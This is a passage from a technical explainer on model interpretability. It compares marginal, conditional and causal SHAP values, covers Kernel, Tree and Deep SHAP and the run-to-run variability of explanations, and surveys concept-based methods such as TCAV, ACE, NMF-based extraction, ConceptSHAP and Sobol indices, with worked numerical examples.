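A baseline of $(0,0)$ also gives 1 and 0. A baseline of $(1,1)$ gives 0 and 0, because switching on a feature that equals its baseline value changes nothing. Likewise, if the baseline for an image is all black, the pure black pixels in a zebra's stripes cannot receive any credit.

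The bank's two income models give the same score as each other for every real applicant. Conditional SHAP values depend only on scores for rows that can occur, so they split the credit equally between the two income columns in both models. Marginal SHAP values also depend on scores for rows in which the two incomes differ, so they split the credit equally for the model that averages the two columns but give all of it to the tax-office column for the model that uses only that column.

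### True to the model or true to the data

Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek, Lundberg and Lee titled their 2020 paper on this choice *True to the model or true to the data?* Other researchers had already argued for one option or the other.

The causal case for the marginal expectation comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They separate a person's real income from the number in the model's income field. Real income may go together with real debt, but anybody can type a different number into the field, and doing so leaves the debt field alone. In the "do" notation, the expected output is

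$$E[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. On this view, Lundberg and Lee should have defined SHAP values with this expectation, which they used only to approximate the conditional one, and researchers who estimate the conditional expectation more accurately are making SHAP worse.

Janzing and colleagues also explain why the unused copy can receive credit even though Shapley's rules give nothing to a player who contributes nothing. The rules apply to the game $v$ rather than directly to the model $f$. Although $f$ ignores the copy, the copy does contribute to $v$ under the conditional expectation.

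Their numerical evidence is less persuasive. In one experiment, they picked four measurements at random from a dataset of 10,299 smartphone recordings and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared both kinds of SHAP value with $w_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, which they treated as the true attribution. The marginal values came closer, but for a linear model that formula is the marginal SHAP value, so the conditional values could not have come closer. The experiment shows how much the two can differ on real data, but not which one is right.

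Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional values partly because they are hard to estimate. Suppose no other borrower in the table shares this applicant's exact income, debt or years in the job. Once any one feature is known, hers is the only matching row, so the expected score becomes her own score. The first feature in each order therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, regardless of the model. Analysts can count near matches instead, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be. When Sundararajan and Najmi raised the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on a diabetes dataset, some attributions changed noticeably.

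The dataset covered 442 patients and ten features, and their linear model used only three of the features. The conditional method still assigned nonzero attributions to the other seven. Their small example shows that the sign of an attribution can also mislead. The data consists of three equally common rows, $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the model is $f(x,y) = 100x + y$. For the input $(1,0)$, the conditional attribution of $y$ is about +16.1. Raising $y$ to 1 raises the output, but the attribution of $y$ falls to about −7.9, because the rows with $y = 1$ include the one where $x$ is 0.

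Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline. They prove that, once the baseline is given, only one method satisfies a list of conditions on the model itself, including that a feature the model doesn't use gets an attribution of zero. The analyst must still choose the baseline, and they consider this flexibility useful. For example, because a rejected applicant cannot change her age, a bank could compare her with a reference person of the same age, which would leave age out of the explanation. They concede that the choice puts an extra burden on the reader. When no baseline is clearly better than another, they offer an average over many baselines, which is the marginal expectation.

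Kumar and colleagues describe the choice as a catch-22. The marginal expectation requires scoring rows unlike anything in the model's training data. In their example, one column is the product of two others, $X_3 = X_1X_2$, and filling in $X_3$ at random almost always breaks that relation. The model has learned little about such rows, but its outputs on them still affect the explanation of an ordinary row. They point out that a dishonest developer can exploit this with a model that discriminates when scoring real applicants but not when scoring the artificial rows that Kernel SHAP creates.

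The conditional expectation has a problem even when calculated exactly, because the attributions depend on which columns count as players. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a duplicated column. For example, in the model $f = x_A x_B$, where the features are independent with mean zero, each feature gets ½ when $x_A = x_B = 1$. If $C$, an exact copy of $B$, becomes a third player, $A$ adds 1 to the output whenever $B$ or $C$ comes before it, which happens in two thirds of the orders. The credit for $A$ therefore rises to ⅔, while $B$ and $C$ get ⅙ each. The combined credit for the duplicated information falls from ½ to ⅓, although no prediction has changed.

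Sundararajan and Najmi's claim that conditional attributions violate linearity has the same source. They attribute one function to $y$ alone, another to $x$ alone, and the sum of the functions to both features, and the attributions for the two functions do not add up to those for the sum. If all three are attributed to both features, the attributions do add up, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

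Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply whichever expectation the analyst uses. For a product of independent features with mean zero, every feature gets the same credit, so $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0.1$ receive ½ each. A positive value also doesn't show what someone should change. If $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$ and $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, a person at $x = 1$ gets a SHAP value of +2. Her score is already the highest possible, so she would be wrong to conclude from the positive value that a higher $x$ would help.

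Some researchers still favour conditional values. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing them, warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another, because outputs for implausible rows mean little in practice. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that marginal and baseline values give too much weight to the model's algebra and too little to the statistics of the data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, which is hard to reconcile with what Kernel SHAP computes.

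Another reply keeps Janzing and colleagues' use of causation but applies it to the world instead of the model's input fields. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses $E[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)]$, where setting a feature also changes whatever it causes. If more schooling raises income, setting a person's schooling also changes her expected income. A related method, asymmetric Shapley values, keeps the conditional expectation but averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. For the duplicated column, where the model uses only $x_1$, these rules give the following results.

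| Rule for the missing feature | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | ½ | ½ |
| Marginal expectation | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, if $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | ½ | ½ |
| Asymmetric, if $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |

*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) treats the marginal, conditional and causal distributions as tools for different purposes. That seems the most reasonable position. Suppose the bank includes sex as a column, but its model ignores it and uses other columns that track sex. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that a nonzero conditional value would convince an auditor that the model uses sex. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who want indirect influence to show up, because it can expose proxies like those used in redlining, where lenders used neighbourhood to exclude people by race. An auditor needs the marginal value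 to check whether the formula uses sex. The conditional value is more useful for checking whether scores carry information about sex, though it can't separate direct use from use through a proxy.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP works on any model that can score a row. It works like LIME, but with weights that produce Shapley values. For a model with $M$ features, the procedure is:

1. Choose a subset of the features and write it as a pattern of ones and zeros.
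2. Keep the input's own values for the features in the subset, and fill the others from each row of the background data in turn.
3. Score the completed rows and average the scores. This estimates $v(S)$.
4. Repeat for many subsets, then fit a weighted linear regression that predicts $v(S)$ from the pattern. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

A subset of $s$ features has the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M-s)}.$$

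With four features, there are four subsets of one feature, six of two and four of three, so the weights are

$$\pi(1) = \frac{3}{4 \cdot 1 \cdot 3} = \frac{1}{4}, \qquad \pi(2) = \frac{3}{6 \cdot 2 \cdot 2} = \frac{1}{8}, \qquad \pi(3) = \frac{3}{4 \cdot 3 \cdot 1} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

The smallest and largest subsets get the most weight. For the empty and full sets, the weight formula divides by zero and gives an infinite weight, so the regression must match those two outputs exactly. This fixes the base value and guarantees local accuracy.

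The example of the three men who shared a $5 profit is small enough to check by hand. With three players, every weight is ⅓. The regression finds the shares that add up to $5 and come closest to what each smaller group earns. The Shapley shares of $3, $2 and $0 miss the earnings of the six smaller groups by 2, 2, 0, 0, 2 and 2, a total squared error of 16. No other division of the $5 has a smaller error. Equal shares, for example, have an error of about 25.3. Lundberg and Lee discovered while preparing their paper that econometricians had already published an equivalent result.

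With $M$ features, the full regression takes time of order $2^M + M^3$. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, but 30 have more than a billion, so Kernel SHAP usually samples subsets in proportion to their weights. Lundberg and Lee compared it with the older sampling method on two decision trees, one using ten features and the other three out of 100. Over 200 repetitions, Kernel SHAP gave more accurate estimates for the same number of model evaluations, especially when the regression favoured coefficients of zero. The older method estimates each feature separately, while the regression uses every evaluation to estimate all of them. The comparison covered only one feature of one input for each tree.

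The background data multiply the amount of computation. With 1,024 subsets and 100 background rows, one explanation needs about 100,000 completed rows, and 9,000 explanations need more than 900 million. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a run of this size took about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

### Faster methods for particular kinds of model

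In a linear model with the marginal expectation, adding feature $j$ to any subset replaces $w_jE[X_j]$ with $w_jx_j$. The change is the same for every subset, so Linear SHAP can compute each attribution as $w_j(x_j - E[X_j])$ without averaging over subsets. The base value is the mean prediction, although Lundberg and Lee give it as the intercept. For $f(x) = 3x + 1$ with a mean $x$ of 2, the input $x = 4$ has a prediction of 13 and an attribution of 6, so the base value must be 7, whereas the intercept is 1.

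Tree SHAP relies on a decision tree having a limited number of leaves, each with a fixed output. Whether an input reaches a leaf depends only on the features tested on the way there. A leaf at depth five involves at most five features, so there are at most 32 combinations of present and missing features to consider, even if the table has hundreds of columns.

A tree might first split borrowers by income. Of the 100 borrowers in the training data, 40 have low income and all score 0.5. The tree then splits the other 60 by debt. The 20 with high debt score 0.6, and the 40 with low debt score 0.9. For an applicant with high income and high debt, Tree SHAP follows her branch at a split if that feature is included. If the feature is left out, Tree SHAP averages the branches, weighting each by its share of the training data.

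| Known features | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.68 |
| Income | ⅓ × 0.6 + ⅔ × 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Debt | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Income's attribution is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.80-0.68) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.60-0.56) = 0.08$, and debt's is −0.16. They add up to −0.08, which is her score of 0.60 minus the average of 0.68.

Kumar and colleagues classify this version of Tree SHAP as conditional, but the third row shows that it only approximates a conditional expectation. If no low-income borrower had high debt, knowing that she had high debt would rule out the low-income branch, and the expected score would be 0.60. The method misses this because the tree contains no information about debt on that branch. For the same reason, it assigns a value of zero to any column that the tree never tests, even an exact copy of a column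 that the tree does test. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi that the algorithm assumes "the distribution generated by the tree". A later version uses the marginal expectation, and Janzing and colleagues note that the SHAP package's tree explainer had changed accordingly by November 2019.

Deep SHAP applies to neural networks, which are chains of simple components. It works backward from the output, calculating SHAP values for the inputs of each component. It divides each input's SHAP value by the difference between that input and its average to get a multiplier, the change in output per unit of input. It multiplies these multipliers along each path through the network, as in the chain rule of calculus, then multiplies the result by the difference between each original feature and its average. This is much faster than sampling subsets, but it treats the network as if it were linear between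 components and the features as if they were independent.

The shortcut can make the explanation depend on how a network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example of the product $x_1x_2x_3$, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. If the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then the result by $x_3$, the shortcut gives half the credit to $x_3$ and a quarter to each of the others. If the network multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets half. Each feature's Shapley value for the whole function is ⅓, however the network does the multiplication.

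### How much explanations vary

The values Kernel SHAP computes depend on which background rows it samples. Hwang and colleagues measured this effect on four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants), Diabetes (392 patients), ACS Income (45,960 people from a US survey) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers). They trained five kinds of model on each, from single decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. For every test case, they ran the explanation five times with different samples of 100 background rows and compared all ten pairs of runs. Separately, they held the explanation settings fixed and retrained the model with different random seeds.

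For a fixed FT-Transformer model, the next table compares ordinary random sampling of background rows with "compress then explain" (CTE), a 2025 method that selects rows to resemble the full dataset as closely as possible.

| Dataset | Test cases | Top feature differs between two runs, random | Same, CTE | Top feature not the same in all five runs, random | Same, CTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 4.9% | 8.1% | 10.1% |
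| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 11.4% | 15.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 32.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |

The set of the top three features changed more often. With random sampling, it differed between two runs in 24% of comparisons on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. The attributions changed much less. Hwang and colleagues measured the overall distance between pairs of explanations and compared it with a benchmark in which credit is assigned to features partly at random. On every dataset, the percentage of pairs whose distance exceeded the benchmark rounded to zero.

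These results are compatible because a small change can reverse the order of two features with nearly equal attributions. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit dataset had serious repayment trouble, and Hwang and colleagues suggest that many attributions in that dataset are small and close together. If so, some changes in the top feature mean little, since neither feature moved the score much. These changes would still matter to a rejected applicant whose letter lists only the top three reasons.

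In one extreme case from the German Credit dataset, the model gave an applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, and no two of the five runs produced the same top three features. The applicant's attribution for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084. For the median applicant in that dataset, by contrast, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed explanations more than resampling the background did, although the pattern depended on the type of model. Resampling changed them more on the two large datasets. This may be because more data makes retrained models more alike, while the background sample stays at 100 rows.

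A larger background reduced disagreement about the top three features. On Give Me Some Credit, it fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it rounded to zero once the explanation used all 313 training rows. On German Credit, about 9–13% of comparisons with neural networks still showed disagreement with the full training set. German Credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets, of which Kernel SHAP sampled at most 1,024, so the choice of subsets could still vary.

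Summarising the background with K-means, which replaces the rows with representative cluster centres, gave similar results across runs, but these differed from the results with the full background. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full background in 78–90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For the decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons with K-means and 6% with random rows. K-means changes the background distribution and therefore the value function, so the SHAP values can be nearly the same in every run and still not measure what the user intended.

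Conditional SHAP values still varied between runs. On the Diabetes dataset, the top feature changed across five runs for 8 of the 79 patients when the model was FT-Transformer and for 10 when it was a simpler neural network, compared with 11 and 13 for marginal values. A difference of three patients is too small to show that conditional estimation is more stable in general.

### Better estimators

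Recent work on estimation addresses different sources of error. In 2025, Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter published a provably accurate way of choosing subsets for Kernel SHAP's regression. It uses leverage scores, which measure how strongly one observation can pull a fitted line towards itself. The method addresses the error from evaluating only some subsets, which matters most for models with many features. It could have helped little, if at all, on Give Me Some Credit, where ten features have 1,024 subsets and Hwang and colleagues' budget covered them all. The variation on that dataset came mainly from the background rows, which CTE tries to choose better. CTE did reduce disagreement about the top feature there, but it did slightly worse than random sampling on German Credit and Diabetes.

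The main difficulty with conditional values is the number of conditional distributions the analyst must estimate, one for each subset of known features. *shapr* provides software for this in R and Python. To estimate the expectations for all the subsets, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses large models pretrained on many different tables.

Hwang and colleagues recommend running an explanation several times and reporting the range of each attribution and rank. Five runs take five times as long, which at their largest scale meant five days of computing instead of one. For a single rejected applicant, five runs would take less than a minute.

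## How importance is assigned to concepts

Kernel SHAP cannot directly switch stripes on and off in a network that labels photographs, because stripes are not one of the network's inputs. To find out how much stripes matter, an analyst must first identify them in the network's activations, then decide how to measure their effect on the output.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

Most later work builds on TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, the analyst does the following:

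1. Collect photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept vector.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move in that direction.
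5. Count the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises.
6. Repeat with new random photographs, and test whether the share differs consistently from 0.5.

Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of input $x$ at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for class $k$, and $v_C^l$ for the concept vector, scaled to length 1. Step 4 calculates a directional derivative:

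$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l.$$

With $X_k$ for all the inputs of class $k$, step 5 gives the TCAV score:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\bigl[S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\bigr].$$

The sum adds 1 for each input whose derivative, its sensitivity to the concept, is positive, and 0 for each of the others.

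Suppose a layer has two activations and the concept vector for stripes is $(0.8, 0.6)$. If the gradient for one zebra photograph is $(2, -1)$, its sensitivity to stripes is $1.6 - 0.6 = 1.0$. A second photograph with gradient $(0.5, -1)$ has a sensitivity of −0.2. If two more photographs have sensitivities of 0.3 and 0.01, three of the four are positive and the TCAV score is 0.75. The sensitivity of 0.01 counts as much as the sensitivity of 1.0. Kim and colleagues mention that an analyst could use the magnitudes instead.

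A TCAV score of 0.75 for stripes means that slightly more striping would raise the zebra score for 75% of the zebra photographs. It doesn't measure how much the stripes already in a photograph contributed to its zebra score.

Step 6 is necessary because a linear classifier produces a direction even when the "concept" is a random set of photographs. A meaningless direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, so its TCAV scores should average about 0.5 over many runs. Kim and colleagues typically train 500 concept vectors and run a two-sided t-test against 0.5, corrected for multiple hypotheses. A concept whose scores stay near 0 also passes the test, because more of it consistently lowers the class score. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, some vectors for "dotted" had high scores for zebras, and the test excluded them.

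The concepts that passed were often the expected ones, such as red for fire engines. Others pointed to biases, such as "female" for aprons. TCAV also helped explain an error in a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases (level 1) as level 2, and its level 1 score was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that is more common at level 2. The doctor who saw this result wanted the network to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1.

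A concept vector represents whatever separates the two sets of photographs, which may not be what the analyst had in mind. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs. If the analyst replaces the random comparison photographs with dotted and meshed textures, the vector separates stripes from other textures instead of from photographs in general. The choice of comparison set plays much the same role as the choice of background data in SHAP.

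### Discovering concepts

TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of and found examples for. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, an algorithm that extracts concepts from photographs. ACE cuts about 50 photographs of one class into segments at three resolutions, to capture textures, parts of objects and whole objects. It resizes each segment to fill the network's input and records the activations. It then uses k-means clustering to group segments with similar activations, removes outliers, and treats each group as a concept. Finally, it ranks the concepts by TCAV score.

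The most important concept for "basketball" in Inception-V3, a widely used image classifier, was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the basketball training photographs and found a jersey in 48. They also pasted pieces of each class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, these pieces were enough for the network to give the right label more than 80% of the time.

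Thirty participants found the groups coherent. They picked the odd one out of six images correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less about how to describe the concepts. On average, 56% used the most common word for a concept or a synonym.

Clustering has several drawbacks. Each segment belongs to only one concept, even if it shows a striped animal on grass. ACE also fills the space around a segment with a constant value, so the network receives an artificial image, and its activations may partly reflect the filling. Pixel-level explanations have the same problem when they replace missing pixels with a baseline. Dropping outliers also discards an unknown amount of information. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) makes this last criticism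 and replaces clustering with matrix factorisation, which makes the loss measurable.

Put the activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per image or piece of an image. Factorisation looks for a short list of concept vectors, the columns of $V$, and a table $U$ of how much of each concept every row contains:

$$(U, V) = \arg\min_{U \geq 0,\, V \geq 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - UV^\top\|_F^2.$$

The expression $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared errors over all entries. Because no entry of $U$ or $V$ can be negative, this is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). For example, let the stripe vector be $(1,0,1)$ and the grass vector $(0,2,1)$. A photograph with activations $(2,2,3)$ then contains two units of stripes and one of grass. K-means would assign the photograph to only one of these concepts.

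Because $UV^\top$ approximates the original activations, an analyst can feed it into the rest of the network and check whether the prediction stays the same. Zhang and colleagues did this with 5 to 50 concepts per class. Principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative amounts, preserved predictions best, followed closely by NMF, and clustering did worst. With 30 or more concepts, using activations reconstructed by NMF or PCA reduced accuracy by 2–5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some users could accept that loss and deploy the approximate model, since its explanations would then be exact.

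*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to random crops of images, which need no artificial filling because modern networks already train on crops. The researchers first average activations over positions because, they point out, grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom would otherwise become separate concepts. They also select images by the network's prediction instead of the true label, so that its mistakes are included. In one such mistake, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT traced the label to two concepts, which the researchers interpreted from the crops as dirt and ski pants. People often wear ski pants when they shovel snow. A different reader might have called the second concept "padded clothing".

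Which of the three techniques is best depends on what the analyst wants. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) tested them in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, using ten classes with 16,000 images each. These are the results for the last layer of ResNet50, another image classifier.

| Technique | Reconstruction error | Share of concept amounts equal to zero | Instability across subsets of the images | Distance of reconstructions from real activations |
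|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

PCA reconstructs activations best, but it uses every concept to describe every image, and its concepts change most when the images change. It can also miss a concept that appears in every example. If all the dog photographs show a dog's head, the head adds nothing to the variation that PCA captures. K-means is the most stable and the least expressive. NMF does reasonably well on all these criteria, which may explain why it is still used. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts et al., 2025), for example, uses it to explain a network's uncertainty.

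A concept discovery technique can find a meaningful concept that the network doesn't use. Grass may account for much of the activation in photographs of St Bernards without affecting the "St Bernard" score, so a concept's importance has to be measured separately.

### The completeness score

Several concepts may each have a high TCAV score but together explain little of what a network does. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim et al., 2019) therefore measures how much of the network's accuracy remains when only the concepts are available.

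For each part of an input, such as a patch of an image, they take the inner product of its activations with each concept vector. They set values below a threshold to zero, on the grounds that a low value means only that the patch is unlike the concept. After rescaling, this gives a list of concept scores $v_c(x)$. A function $g$ then tries to rebuild the activations from the concept scores, and the rest of the network, $h$, makes a prediction from the rebuilt activations. The completeness score is

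$$\eta(c_1, \ldots, c_m) = \frac{\sup_g P\bigl[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\bigr] - a_r}{P\bigl[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\bigr] - a_r}.$$

The first term in the numerator is the accuracy with the best possible $g$, the first term in the denominator is the accuracy of the full network $f$, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of guessing. With ten equally common classes, guessing is right 10% of the time. If the network is right 90% of the time and the best accuracy using only the concepts is 74%, the completeness score is $(0.74 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.8$.

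Yeh and colleagues use a small neural network with 500 hidden units as $g$. They train only $g$ and keep $h$ fixed so that the score still reflects the model they want to explain. It does so only partly, because the target $y$ is the true label rather than the model's prediction, so $g$ learns whatever mapping from concepts to activations gives correct answers. It could even correct some of the model's mistakes, and the formula doesn't cap the score at 1. A high score shows that the concepts carry enough information to predict well through the last part of the network, but doesn't prove that the network used them to reach its own answers.

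Complete concepts are not necessarily understandable either. Ignoring the threshold and rescaling, any set of independent directions preserves all the information in a layer's activations if it has as many directions as the layer has dimensions, even if they are chosen at random. Yeh and colleagues suggest that when the completeness score is very high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may be relying on something that is hard to explain.

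They also use completeness to discover concepts. Their method adjusts the concept vectors and $g$ together to maximise

$$\log P\bigl[h_y(g(v_c(x)))\bigr] + \lambda_1 \frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{x' \in T_k} \Phi(x') \cdot c_k}{mK} - \lambda_2 \frac{\sum_{j \neq k} c_j \cdot c_k}{m(m-1)}.$$

The first term rewards accurate prediction. In the second term, $T_k$ is the set of the $K$ patches closest to concept $k$, and $\Phi(x')$ is a patch's activations. This term rewards concepts whose examples form a tight group. The third term penalises concepts that resemble each other. Unlike ACE, the method searches for concepts across all classes at once, so a concept such as grass can apply to both squirrels and rabbits.

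### ConceptSHAP

The completeness score describes a set of concepts. To divide it among them, Yeh and colleagues apply the Shapley formula, with concepts as the players and $\eta$ as the value function. For a set $C$ of $m$ concepts, the ConceptSHAP value of concept $i$ is

$$s_i(\eta) = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\bigl[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\bigr].$$

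They justify it with four axioms, essentially those of Shapley's original proof, and not the consistency condition that Lundberg and Lee used:

- Efficiency: the values of all the concepts add up to $\eta(C)$.
- Symmetry: if two concepts add the same amount to every group that contains neither, they get the same value.
- Dummy: a concept that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: if $\eta$ and $\eta'$ are two completeness scores, then $s_i(a_1\eta + a_2\eta') = a_1 s_i(\eta) + a_2 s_i(\eta')$.

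Efficiency holds only if the empty set of concepts scores zero, so $a_r$ must be the best accuracy achievable without concepts. If 90% of the photographs show dogs, $a_r$ is 0.9, because a function that always answers "dog" is right 90% of the time.

Additivity lets the analyst break a concept's importance down by class. Yeh and colleagues define a completeness score $\eta_j$ for each class $j$, using only the examples of that class in the numerator. The overall score is the average of these scores, weighted by class size, so a concept's overall value is the same weighted average of its class values. If half the photographs show zebras and half show horses, and stripes have a value of 0.5 for zebras and 0.1 for horses, the overall value of stripes is 0.3.

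The axioms determine how credit is divided once $\eta$ is given, but $\eta$ depends on the layer, the threshold, how flexible $g$ is, and which other concepts are in the set. Two copies of the same concept would share the credit, and Yeh and colleagues remove near-duplicates before calculating anything. The computation also grows quickly with the number of concepts. Ten concepts form 1,024 groups, and by the definition each group needs its own best $g$.

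ConceptSHAP divides accuracy over a whole dataset, which makes it closer to SAGE than to the SHAP values for one prediction.

### Two concepts that matter only together

Yeh and colleagues motivate their score with an exclusive-or (XOR) example. Suppose concepts $a$ and $b$ each appear independently in half of all images, and the model outputs 1 if exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. As with the two coin-flip columns, knowing whether one concept is present doesn't help predict the output, but knowing about both determines it.

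| Known concepts | Best accuracy | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 |
| $a$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each concept therefore gets

$$s_a = s_b = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With $m$ concepts in the XOR, every group except the full set scores zero, and each concept gets $1/m$.

Yeh and colleagues argue that TCAV might not find these concepts because it assumes a first-order relationship, one in which a small step towards the concept has a consistent effect on the output. To see how this can fail, take a smooth function that agrees with XOR whenever $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1:

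$$f(a,b) = a + b - 2ab, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = 1 - 2b.$$

Class 1 contains two kinds of images, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is +1 for the first and −1 for the second. If the two kinds are equally common, the TCAV score for $a$ is 0.5, the value the significance test treats as no relation. The same is true of $b$, so TCAV would discard the only two concepts the model uses.

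The individual sensitivities are large, though, and the information is lost only in step 5, when TCAV counts their signs over the class. Averaging their absolute values instead would give 1 for both concepts. So XOR is a serious objection to the TCAV score but a weaker one to concept sensitivities in general.

### Attribution in concept space

By 2023 there were several ways to extract concepts and a few ways to score them, usually sold as packages. Fel and colleagues separated the two steps. In their framework, extraction is always a search for $U$ and $V$ with $A \approx UV^\top$, and K-means, PCA and NMF differ only in the constraints they place on the two matrices. Once the analyst has written an image as a list of concept amounts $u = (u_1, \ldots, u_k)$, the rest of the network is a function of those amounts:

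$$y = h(uV^\top).$$

This is an ordinary model with $k$ inputs, so any feature attribution method will work on it. TCAV uses the gradient of $y$ with respect to $u_i$. CRAFT uses total Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies each concept amount by a random number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$\frac{E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}\bigl(h((u \odot m)V^\top) \mid m_{\sim i}\bigr)\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(h((u \odot m)V^\top)\bigr)},$$

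where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $m_{\sim i}$ is every multiplier except $m_i$. The result is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if every other multiplier were fixed. It includes concept $i$'s interactions with other concepts.

Sobol indices can therefore detect an XOR. For an image that contains both concepts, the smooth function above becomes $m_a + m_b - 2m_am_b$, and each concept has a total index of 1. The indices add up to 2 because each one counts the whole interaction. But for an image that contains only $a$, the output is just $m_a$, so $a$ gets 1 and $b$ gets 0. The model outputs 1 for this image partly because $b$ is absent, but the index for $b$ doesn't reflect this because zero multiplied by a random number is still zero. A zero baseline hides absent concepts in the same way that a black baseline hides the black pixels in a picture.

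Fel and colleagues adapted seven more methods, including integrated gradients; occlusion, which removes one concept at a time; and RISE, which averages the output over random masks that leave the concept in. They compared the methods using tests adapted from pixel attribution. C-Deletion sets concepts to zero in order of importance and records how fast the class score falls. C-Insertion starts with all concepts at zero and restores them in the same order. C-μFidelity removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in the score with the total importance of each group.

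Their main theoretical result concerns the penultimate layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, $y = aW + b$. Replacing $a$ with $uV^\top$ gives

$$y = b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i w_i, \qquad w_i = V_i^\top W.$$

Each concept contributes $u_i w_i$ regardless of the others. Fel and colleagues prove that a method is optimal for C-Deletion and C-Insertion if it ranks concepts by this product, and optimal for C-μFidelity if its scores are a rising straight-line function of it. Occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input all return the product itself. (The paper's appendix gives half the product for integrated gradients, an error that doesn't affect the proof.) RISE returns $b + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\sum_j u_j w_j + u_i w_i\bigr)$, which also meets both conditions. Shapley values with a baseline of zero would meet them too, because each concept's contribution is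 independent of the others, which is also what makes Linear SHAP simple.

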